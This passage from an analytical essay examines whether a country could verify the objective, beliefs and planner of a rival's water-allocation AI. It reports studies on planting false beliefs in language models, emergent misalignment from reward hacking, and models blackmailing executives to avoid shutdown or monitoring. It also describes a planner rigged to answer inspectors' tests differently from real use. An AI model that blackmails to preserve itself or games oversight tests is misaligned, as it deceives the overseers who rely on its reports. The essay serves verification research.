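A declaration therefore has to state what it covers. "Maximise the number of people supplied" leaves A free to choose the horizon, the discount rate and the attitude to risk. B can't safely guess them, because a wrong guess about the discount rate can make an honest AI look dishonest. "Maximise the expected total number of people supplied over the next twenty years, counting each year equally" fixes all three. A maximin planner or a one-year horizon would violate that declaration. The longer wording still leaves A to decide which plans the AI considers, when it stops searching and how it breaks ties.

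### Working out the planner from behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 means that behavior alone cannot reveal the planner, so researchers must add assumptions to infer it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated people walking to a place to eat. Alice prefers a vegetarian cafe, but the shortest route passes a donut store, and she gives in when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route. Alice's planner wrongly treats her preference for the cafe as fixed.

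Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs and this kind of inconsistency together. When an agent chose donuts two times out of three, the program inferred a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts. But the program had to start with a short list of planner types, a formula for random errors and a range for every unknown quantity. Even then, Beth might also have taken her detour because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

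Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either it plans nearly optimally or the observer knows its objective in some of the tasks. The second condition holds for B. Their agents had various biases and moved around small grids. The network used 7,000 examples with known objectives to learn how each agent planned, then inferred the objectives in 1,000 others. Pursuing the inferred objectives earned 89.5% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 67.0% for objectives inferred by assuming optimal planning and 79.7% for those inferred by assuming optimal planning with random errors.

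The network was also a source of error. For an agent that planned optimally, an exact model of the planner earned 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. When the network had neither known objectives nor a nearly optimal planner to start from, the result was close to zero. B would care more about predicting an agent's next move. In new grids, the learned planner predicted 62% of an optimal agent's moves and 55% of a short-sighted one's. These scores are low partly because several moves are often equally good.

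Later work still needs extra assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from behavior paired with known objectives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires an upper limit on how far each agent falls short of the best policy. A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of where the rewards are, but an optimist risks going near it, which reveals which reward is larger.

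Banerjee and colleagues study a situation close to B's, and the closest of those considered here, because their observer knows the objective and has to infer what the agent ignores. Using the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers, they estimated biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars much less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to the cars anyway, so the bias rarely affected their routes. Such a bias does no harm while it leaves behavior unchanged, but B could not rule it out from the record, and it might matter in conditions the record does not include. Banerjee and colleagues also supplied the list of possible biases and tested the method only on simulated drivers.

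In their survey, Rawat and Rust calculate that a problem with ten states and four actions has 431 unknown numbers across the discount factor, objective and beliefs, but a complete record of behavior supplies only 30. Knowing the objective and the discount factor removes 31 unknowns, leaving 400, all of them beliefs. This count already assumes that the agent plans optimally. They also describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. The researchers could assume that a server wants to win the game, but they also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

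### Will capable systems all plan alike?

One might object that better AI will solve this problem by itself. Two perfect planners with the same objective and beliefs choose the same action unless several actions tie for best, so the room for steering should shrink as planners approach perfection. A also has its own reasons to want a competent AI.

The objection is sound when search takes little computation and one option is clearly better. With four actions and values of 76 and 44, any competent planner that maximises expected value finds the shipment to B, and B can check the result on paper. But making a planner more capable does not change the criterion it uses to choose. A flawless maximin planner still splits the reserve, and a planner with a one-year horizon and unlimited computing power still rejects dredging.

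Searching a vast set of options is hard even for capable systems. The best models in Bansal and colleagues' market came close to the ideal result when the search tool worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof that, in the worst case, the work needed to plan grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities, whatever method the planner uses. For a reservoir with three such quantities (say water level, snowpack and soil moisture) and one continuous choice of flow, halving the permitted error multiplies the proven minimum amount of work by 128. Many real problems have structure that makes them easier, but better AI cannot remove the worst-case limit.

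A nearly optimal planner can also consistently favor A when the options are close. Splitting the reserve supplies 70,000 people, which is 92% of the best possible head count, but if half of them live in B, B's average supply falls from 76,000 people to 35,000. Among 281 trillion plans, there may be thousands within 1% of the best, and some of them will suit A much better than others.

Kireyev's hotel bookings suggest that AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable, but not more alike. The more capable models relied more steadily on price and quality but differed in how they weighed the two. At a nightly rate of $250, the models' choices implied that an extra point in a hotel's review score was worth $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller Mini and $500 for Nano, the smallest. Nobody had told the models how to weigh price against quality, so these are differences in preference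 rather than planning skill. They still matter to B wherever a declared objective leaves something unspecified.

Long reasoning may add another kind of variation. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), the longer a model reasons, the larger the share of its errors that are inconsistent from one attempt to the next. These errors do not favor A by themselves, but A could run the planner twenty times and act on the plan it liked best.

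B can catch a bad planner without searching every plan, because scoring a plan is usually much easier than finding a good one. If B may submit its own plans, and the AI has to score them with the verified objective and beliefs, any plan that beats the AI's choice by a clear margin exposes a fault in the planner. An AI that had considered only two plans, sending the water to A and withholding it, would have to score B's suggestion at 76.

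## Can a language model's beliefs be changed while its stated aims stay the same?

So far we have assumed that country A can change its AI's beliefs or planner without changing the objective, as an engineer might replace one module of a program. This may not be possible with a language model, because its aims and beliefs depend on the same weights. The objective A would declare is a written specification, plus the training meant to make the model follow it. What the model treats as true also comes from training.

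Training on new text adjusts the weights to make that text more likely, and nothing limits the change to one fact. A document that makes a false claim also has a tone and an implied author, and it suggests what matters and what is normal. The model may pick up any of this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the best-known case of this spillover, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without saying that the code was insecure, and the model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

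A's plan therefore works only if a planted belief is strong enough to guide the model's actions and planting it does not change the model's aims. Researchers have measured the strength of planted beliefs much more thoroughly than their effect on aims.

### Does the distinction apply to language models at all?

Researchers usually say a language model believes a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, uses "belief" and "value" only to describe measured behavior and internal representations.

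Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether describing models as having beliefs helps to predict what they do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with an unknown result. For each case, they asked for three estimates of how likely the event was and 13 yes-or-no decisions that depended on it. They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one kind of output (estimates or decisions) correctly ordered roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases on the other kind. The figure was much lower for weaker models.

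Some of the prompts also set the payoffs. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as ordering a needless test, the model should order the test whenever the probability of disease is above one third. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder show, switched from no to yes close to the threshold its instructions implied. The two weaker models switched further from it, and weaker models often said yes only at a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet.

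So it seems possible to change a capable model's payoffs without changing its belief. Choices alone could not have shown this, because under the exchange rule, different combinations of beliefs and payoffs can explain the same choices. Smolin and Wilder address this by assuming that the probabilities a model states are centered on its actual belief. Their payoffs also came from the prompt, whereas the aims in A's declaration would come mostly from training.

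Their results also complicate the idea that a model's beliefs are stored in its weights. They had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning it had written. Two copies of A's AI with identical weights could therefore reach the reservoir with different estimates of the chance of drought.

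### Planting a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on planted beliefs. It defines *belief depth* as the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. It measures depth by whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it (*generality*), whether the belief survives challenge and self-criticism (*robustness*), and whether the network's *internal representation* of the fact resembles its representation of true statements.

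The researchers planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time and mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example of a planted fact | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing to contradict it |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports that contradict it |
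| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on a closer look |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For *prompting*, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that the model reads before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. *Mechanistic editing* finds where the network links two concepts, such as a cake and its baking temperature, and overwrites the link. *Synthetic document finetuning* continues the model's training on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and reports, all written as though the fact were true. The main runs used 40,000 such documents of about 500 words or word fragments each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

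Finetuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, only part of the full set, was typically enough to instill the false beliefs, though the least plausible facts benefited from more. Generating a full set cost about $80, so a state could afford to do this.

### Does the model act on it?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether implanted beliefs generalize by setting tasks that involved the false fact only indirectly. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one. Prompting and finetuning passed, except on egregiously false facts in the practical tasks, while mechanistic editing mostly failed.

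One of the transcripts comes close to A's situation. The planted belief was that traders unconsciously place their orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, a theory credited to an invented researcher. Given the routine task of improving an underperforming trading algorithm, the model proposed rebuilding it around the false theory, cited the invented research as the foundation and wrote the first lines of code. The goal was still to predict prices better.

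Some planted beliefs have wider effects. A false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The planted beliefs were just as strong when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, even though all the documents were in English.

### Does the belief survive a challenge?

Someone who suspected that a model held a false belief would presumably start by arguing with it. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find errors in text that stated the planted fact, and had a second model argue against that fact for four rounds.

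Models given false beliefs through prompts tended to abandon them under this treatment. Finetuned models mostly kept theirs, and some tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the documents. Egregiously false beliefs were less robust. The model finetuned on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

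Longer reasoning also made almost no difference to planted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in it and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers did not test longer reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that length. A newer system that makes better use of long reasoning might be more likely to reject planted beliefs, although larger models in their tests, up to 72 billion parameters, held them at least as firmly as small ones.

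In their most surprising result, the models still adopted all but the egregious claims when every training document opened with a notice that its contents were false. The models easily recognized such a document as untrustworthy when asked about it afterwards.

A model that seems to hold a planted belief may only be playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises this concern and adds that checking whether the model really holds such a belief is no easier than checking any other belief. Slocum and colleagues tested a model that they had only instructed to pretend, and it gave the false answers at first. Unlike the finetuned models, it did poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. This makes it unlikely that the finetuned models were simply pretending, though a more consistent form of role-play could still pass the test.

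### What shows up inside the network?

Slocum and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use the network's internal activity to sort statements into true and false. They trained the first set on general knowledge. After the model had been prompted or finetuned with the planted fact, these probes usually classified that fact as true and the real fact as false, again except for egregious facts.

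The second test was harder to pass. The team planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not planted. They then used probes to search for any single direction in the network's activity that separated false from true, training each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and testing it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

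A successful detection does not prove that the model disbelieves the fact. The probe may instead have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. The method also requires many facts that were planted in the same model and that the researchers already know are false, and B would not have these.

Planted facts left other traces. The finetuned models brought up the subject of the planted fact more often than the original model did, sometimes in largely unrelated conversations. When asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, they often named the planted one. Slocum and colleagues reduced these traces but could not remove them completely. They wanted the edits to look natural because other researchers use models with planted beliefs to practice auditing.

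### Planting a belief through the prompt

Changing a model's beliefs by finetuning requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source.

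The original model, Qwen3-8B, met that standard on simple questions 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. On indirect questions about most kinds of fact, this model did nearly as well as models finetuned only on the fact being tested. It did worse than they did on practical tasks, where it more often cited the prompt as its source, and when directly challenged. After two rebuttals it still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model. The approach may also work less well in larger models. A 27-billion-parameter version answered in line with the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

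Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates the network's intermediate activity into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared among the tool's top ten words just after the model had read the fact. In the original model, the average count was 0.53 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. In the trained model, it was about 0.01 for both, so this internal sign of disbelief had almost disappeared.

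Sutradhar and Roger then added a round of training that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without attributing it to the prompt. The belief rate rose again and matched ordinary finetuning on some tests. But the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt, and they warn that the reward makes their measure harder to trust. This matters a good deal between rivals, because if A knows which test B will use, A can train a model to pass it.

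The comparison also shows that finetuning a model on a single false fact can make it more likely to believe in other things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including rivers, minerals and companies they had made up. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real. After finetuning on one false fact, the average was 34%, compared with 12% for the prompt-based model. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so B would not notice the damage from those scores.

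### Do the aims stay where they were?

Slocum and colleagues did not measure the models' aims before and after their edits, and they say they studied isolated facts rather than normative beliefs. Other experiments have had mixed results.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to changing a model's beliefs while leaving its values unchanged. They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone who believes they are incapable, unlovable or worthless, or who believes the opposite of one of these. They then tested the models with a questionnaire, written by clinicians, that offered six replies to each of 96 situations, one for each belief. On kinds of question the training had not covered, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to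 24 percentage points more often than before training.

The belief also changed what the models did. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained to see themselves as incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. Yet on a standard set of questions that reveals emergent misalignment, at most 0.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models known to have emergent misalignment.

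That is the result A would hope for, but the test is coarse. It detects a model that has turned malicious, but would probably miss one that had begun to count a person in A as worth 1.2 people in B. The beliefs tested were also about the model itself, and those are harder to separate from aims than beliefs about rainfall. Models trained to see themselves as worthless stated a need of their own less often, which could be a change in their beliefs or in their aims.

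Jose and Stastny found a case where changing a model's beliefs also changed its aims. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in a task, for example by ending a program before any test can run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case largely prevents the broader misalignment, so Jose and Stastny tested whether instilling the same idea before that training would also prevent it. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws.

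The model passed the tests of belief depth. It spoke well of reward hacking and defended the view in debate. Researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. The planted belief was supposed to protect the model but made it more misaligned. On a misalignment score averaged over ten measures, models with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while models that had learned to cheat without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Even before the coding problems, the belief had somewhat worsened the model's behavior, though only on one test, where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed.

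Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, although they praised cheating, strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. When they planted a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, later training brought out the intended trait. They also cite work by Chloe Li and colleagues, who planted an association between a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training on one of the two traits could then bring out the other. Even if B tested A's system thoroughly and found its aims acceptable, the next update could change those aims while looking harmless.

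These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgement. I expect a false drought forecast would disturb a model's aims much less. But the training itself can change a model's behaviour, whatever the planted facts are about. Sutradhar and Roger ran a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive will shut it down and is having an affair. The original 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs. After the training on planted facts and the extra round of rewards, it did so in 33 of 240. The rate was about as low in runs with no planted fact (13 of 120), so the change seems to come from the training. B would see a better-behaved system and have no reason to suspect that anyone had tried to change its beliefs.

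The same experiment somewhat supports the distinction between facts and goals. The model blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs without an instruction to put results ahead of ethics, and in 23 of 60 with it. When nearly the same sentence was placed in the slot for facts, as a statement about what the assistant's goal was, the model blackmailed in 14 of 60 runs. The samples are small, but this model seems to have responded differently to being given a goal than to being told that it had one.

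### From the laboratory to the reservoir

B cannot rule out a planted belief by approving the written specification and watching the model follow it. Plausible false facts are the easiest to plant and the hardest to detect, and A would want a plausible one anyway, because it could be mistaken for an honest error.

But the experiments do not show that A could set the probability an AI assigns to an event. Slocum and colleagues planted statements that are either true or false and counted how many answers agreed with them. The AI will send the reserve to A only if its estimate of the chance of drought there rises from 0.3 to more than 0.625. Training it on documents claiming that A is usually the country in drought might raise the estimate that far, or might produce a model that repeats the claim and still splits the water. A planted belief might also fade in later training. OpenAI researchers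 whom Jose and Stastny cite found that documents meant to improve a model's alignment often lost their effect after further training.

Researchers made all of these edits in laboratories and knew which belief to ask about. None of the studies shows a state altering a deployed system, and none combines the measurements needed to tell whether the reserve's AI would keep its aim when its beliefs were changed. An experiment could plant a false claim about the drought and check that the allocations change. It could then give the AI choices where the forecast no longer matters because the drought has already struck in a known place, such as supplying 50,000 people in A or 55,000 in B. A model that still counts everyone equally would supply the 55,000, while one that now gives people in A more than 1.1 times the weight of people in B would supply the 50,000.

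## What would verified beliefs add to a verified objective?

Suppose B's inspector could confirm the AI's beliefs as firmly as its objective. Only the planner would then be unverified, and B could calculate what a competent AI would do. B might even be able to infer the beliefs from the AI's choices, without looking inside the system, because it already knows the objective.

### Three inferences

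Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set this idea beside two older ones.

| Known | Inferred | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and world model | Behavior | Planning |
| Behavior and world model | Objective | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Behavior and objective | World model | Extracting a world model |

They use "world model" to mean the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In this sense, the chance that the next drought strikes A is part of the world model, although we have been treating it as the prior.

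In the reservoir example, we use planning to predict a shipment to B, and inverse reinforcement learning to look for the objectives that would explain it. With extraction, we start from the shipment and the head count and infer what the AI must believe. If the AI uses the payoffs in the table, it must put the chance of a drought in A at 0.375 or less.

All three inferences assume a competent planner. Without one, predictions go wrong, and an observer who reasons backwards from the AI's behavior blames the objective or the beliefs for a fault in the planner.

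### What a measured belief adds

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows how much it helps to know people's beliefs when their objective is unknown. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' behavior. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave the hand a good rating when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked like it was grasping it. A developer who knows only what the hand did will conclude that the evaluators like to see it in front of the ball, but one who also knows what they believed will conclude that they like grasping, and can then reward that.

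Lang and Forré model a rating as a sum over features of the behavior. Each term multiplies how much the evaluator values a feature by how strong they believe that feature was. Replacing the believed strengths with the actual ones gives the behavior's true worth. If the developer knows the believed strengths, each rating gives one equation for the evaluator's values.

Some ambiguity about people's values can remain. Suppose officials rate an AI's reports about the canal, and every report leaves them believing that the AI delivered water and kept the canal in repair. A rating of 10 could mean that they value delivery at 9 and repairs at 1, or the reverse. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity comes from exactly those differences in values that never change a rating. In this example, the officials could remove it by rating one report that convinced them water had arrived through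 a neglected canal. The work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people think in.

### How to extract a world model from choices

B has the objective and needs the beliefs. The method of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that accept goals as instructions. The simplest goal is to reach some state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require several of these sub-goals in order, or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in any one alternative.

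The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The environment must also have finitely many states and fixed probabilities. The agent must be able to see which state it is in and reach any state from any other.

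To find one of the agent's probabilities, the inspector offers it a choice between two predictions about how often something will happen. Suppose B gives A's AI the goal of either opening valve 1 and having at most r of the next ten droughts strike A, or opening valve 2 and having more than r strike A. The valves only show which alternative the AI has chosen. The AI cannot influence the weather, so it picks the alternative it considers more likely.

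When r is 0, an AI with the right odds opens valve 2, because there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten droughts strikes A. B then raises r one step at a time. The chance of at most two droughts in A is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so the AI switches to valve 1 when r reaches 3. An AI that puts the chance of a drought in A at 0.7 does not switch until r reaches 7. If the AI switches at 3, its estimate lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. If B asks about a hundred droughts and the AI switches at 30, its estimate lies between 0.296 and 0.306.

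Richens and colleagues point out that their method requires the agent's choices under several goals, just as inverse reinforcement learning may require several environments. An AI that only maximises a head count will not take on new goals, but B could build the same choice into a simulated case where the right prediction supplies 100,000 people and the wrong one supplies nobody. B needs such cases because an ordinary allocation reveals much less. The procedure uses only the AI's choices, so A would not have to hand over the network's weights.

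Their main theorem shows that agents that succeed in the real world must have an accurate world model. An AI with the false 0.7 is not such an agent. When r is 5, it opens valve 2, which wins about 5% of the time, while valve 1 would have won 95% of the time. B would learn from these failures that something was wrong. To find out what the AI believes, B can use a variant of the theorem that assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own world model*. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limits on the error.

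The method cannot reveal the beliefs of an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that acts optimally on all such goals whatever the probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about those probabilities. The method could therefore fail to reveal the beliefs of a planner with a one-year horizon.

### How accurate is the extracted model?

If P is the probability that B wants to recover, the error is at most

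√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper and the agent gets more competent. B mainly needs to distinguish a belief of 0.3 from one of 0.375, the point at which the AI stops sending everything to B. The formula guarantees that precision at a depth of 76 for an agent that never falls short, and at a depth of 151 for one with a failure rate δ of 0.5. The same precision is possible for any failure rate below 1 if the goals are deep enough.

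Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the condition, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Two papers from 2026 extend the result. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents to randomize and to see only part of their situation. The failure rate must be below one half, and with goals of depth 2n + 1 the error is at most

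√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

An agent that sees nothing must still know its world because its goals refer to the true states. It has to know the odds to choose well between those goals, even if it never finds out whether it succeeded. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. B could ask the AI to choose between predicting that the next drought strikes A and predicting that the next three all strike B. At the true odds, these have chances of 30% and 34%, so the AI should choose the three droughts in B. If B makes it four droughts, their chance falls to 24% and the AI should choose the drought in A. If the AI always picks the likelier prediction, these two answers place its estimate of the chance that the next drought strikes A between 27.6% and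 31.8%. With such questions, the error falls roughly as log n / n.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no real agent is competent at everything. They prove that for any agent that falls short of the optimum and bases each action only on the goal and the current state, some sufficiently deep goal will push it below any given standard. They therefore certify one transition at a time. For each r, the agent chooses between having an event happen exactly r times in n trials and having it happen exactly r + 1 times. The point where it switches gives a range for its estimate, and the transition passes if the true probability lies in that range. With ten droughts and no allowance for failure, an honest AI's range is 0.27 to 0.36, which includes 0.3, so it passes. The range for the AI with the false prior is 0.64 to 0.73, so it does not. For a certified transition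 with δ below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The table compares the three limits, in percentage points, for a probability of 0.3 and goals of depth 201.

| Setting | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees everything and never randomizes | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| The agent may randomize and see only part of its situation | 6.9 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
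| One certified transition | 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

Certification is far more precise for a reliable agent but loses its advantage as the failure rate rises. It also requires B to know the true probability, at least approximately, beforehand. B's hydrologists could estimate this for droughts, but probably not for a burst dam.

Rare disasters are a problem for the general method too. As an event gets rarer, the error limit shrinks more slowly than the event's probability, so an agent can be competent without knowing how likely a rare event is. To be sure of distinguishing a one-in-1,000 chance of a burst from a one-in-750 chance, B would need goals with about 18,000 sub-goals. The theorem also requires a way back from every state, so it does not apply if the AI expects a burst to be permanent. This method therefore cannot find false beliefs about irreversible disasters, which are the false beliefs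 that last longest.

The extracted model also leaves out some causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. B might learn that the AI expects low rivers and dry soil to occur together, but not what it would expect of the soil if engineers refilled the river.

### How economists measure beliefs

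Economists have long tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. B could adapt their usual method by offering the AI a simulated choice between two projects. The first supplies 100,000 people if the next drought strikes A and nobody otherwise. The second supplies a fixed number of people in either case. An honest AI takes the fixed supply once it exceeds 30,000 people, while an AI with the false prior takes it only once it exceeds 70,000. A single offer of 50,000 therefore distinguishes the two, even if the planner looks only one year ahead.

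When applied to people, the method assumes that a prize is worth the same to them in every state. If it isn't, the exchange rule applies and we can't determine their beliefs from their bets. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious". B avoids this problem because it has verified the objective. This is perhaps the best reason to inspect the objective first.

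Economists also disagree about whether the true belief matters. Some argue that any pair of beliefs and utilities that predicts a person's bets is good enough. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people use beliefs for much more than predicting bets, and cites Manski (2004) on the practical importance of measuring them. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to base decisions on the expert's actual estimate.

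*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows how misleading it can be to assume, as is usual, that a dollar is worth the same to someone whatever happens. A man is paralyzed and may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. Under the usual assumption, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she would value money much more if he were well enough to enjoy it with her, so she must think his chance is lower than 90%.

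Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife about a different event. Suppose the man enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he received, so ordinary bets reveal her beliefs about which it was. She says there is an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he does not. These answers fit the known 50% only if she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovering in the trial. She therefore thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is also the chance she gives him without the trial.

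Once her belief is settled, we can infer her utility from her insurance choice. A dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The method works only if she accepts the 50% figure, thinks the drug has some effect, and thinks the placebo has none. If B began to doubt its reading of the AI's objective, a secret coin toss to decide whether to seed clouds over A could serve the same purpose as the drug trial.

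A simpler test reveals only the direction of an error. In *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021), a voter states their candidate's chance of winning, with a prize for accuracy. They then choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them both a prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The second gives them just the prize or just the donation. A voter who would enjoy the prize more after a victory prefers to have the prize and the donation together, and the same preference leads them to overstate the candidate's chances. Choosing the first coin toss therefore shows that the voter stated a higher probability than they believed.

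### A planner built to mislead

All these methods assume that the AI answers the test questions with the beliefs it acts on, but Country A can build an AI that doesn't. A could give the AI two forecasts, and have the planner use 0.3 for the test questions and 0.7 for real allocations. The planner could easily recognize the test questions, because questions about how many of the next ten droughts will strike A look nothing like a normal year at the reservoir. The AI would answer all of B's questions competently, and B would extract an accurate world model that had no influence on how the AI allocated water.

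Richens and colleagues make clear that their theorem shows the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. Finding out which model the AI uses would mean looking inside the network, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

B might notice that the AI's allocations did not match its answers, but B would not know why. If the planner never considered sending a shipment to B or splitting it, an inspector who assumed the planner was competent would conclude that its forecast was false. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that whenever an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model under which the same behavior would do well. They make no claim about transitions that fail their test, because the fault could lie in either the planning or the model.

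### What stays open after each check

The next table assumes that B can somehow verify each part of the system directly. Each number in brackets is the lowest true expected value, in thousands of people supplied.

| Verified | Possible actions if the planner is honest | Possible actions if A may have rigged the planner | What B still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | All four (10) | All four (10) | The odds the AI uses, what it expects each action to do, and how it chooses |
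| Objective and prior | All four (10) | All four (10) | Whether the AI thinks, for example, that the gate to B will fail |
| Objective, prior and world model | Send to B (76) | All four (10) | Which actions the AI considers, when it stops searching and how it compares them |
| Objective, prior, world model and planner | Send to B (76) | Send to B (76) | Whether the verified figures match the real world |

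Verifying only the odds of drought does not improve the worst case, because the AI may still expect any release to burst the dam. B would do better to verify the table of consequences first, because that helps under an honest planner even when the odds are unknown.

If A may have rigged the planner, verified beliefs can't guarantee what the AI will do, but they help B locate the fault afterwards. If the AI sends the water to A after B has confirmed the objective, prior and world model, the fault must be in the planner, and A can no longer blame the decision on an honest disagreement about the weather.

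### Testing the policy directly

B could also test what the AI does, without a theory of its objective or beliefs. Testing catches a harmful decision whether the objective, the beliefs or the planner caused it, and may be the best approach for a narrow system. If the AI never randomizes and its choice depends only on which of ten forecasts it receives, testing it once on each forecast reveals its whole policy, provided it behaves the same way in tests as in use.

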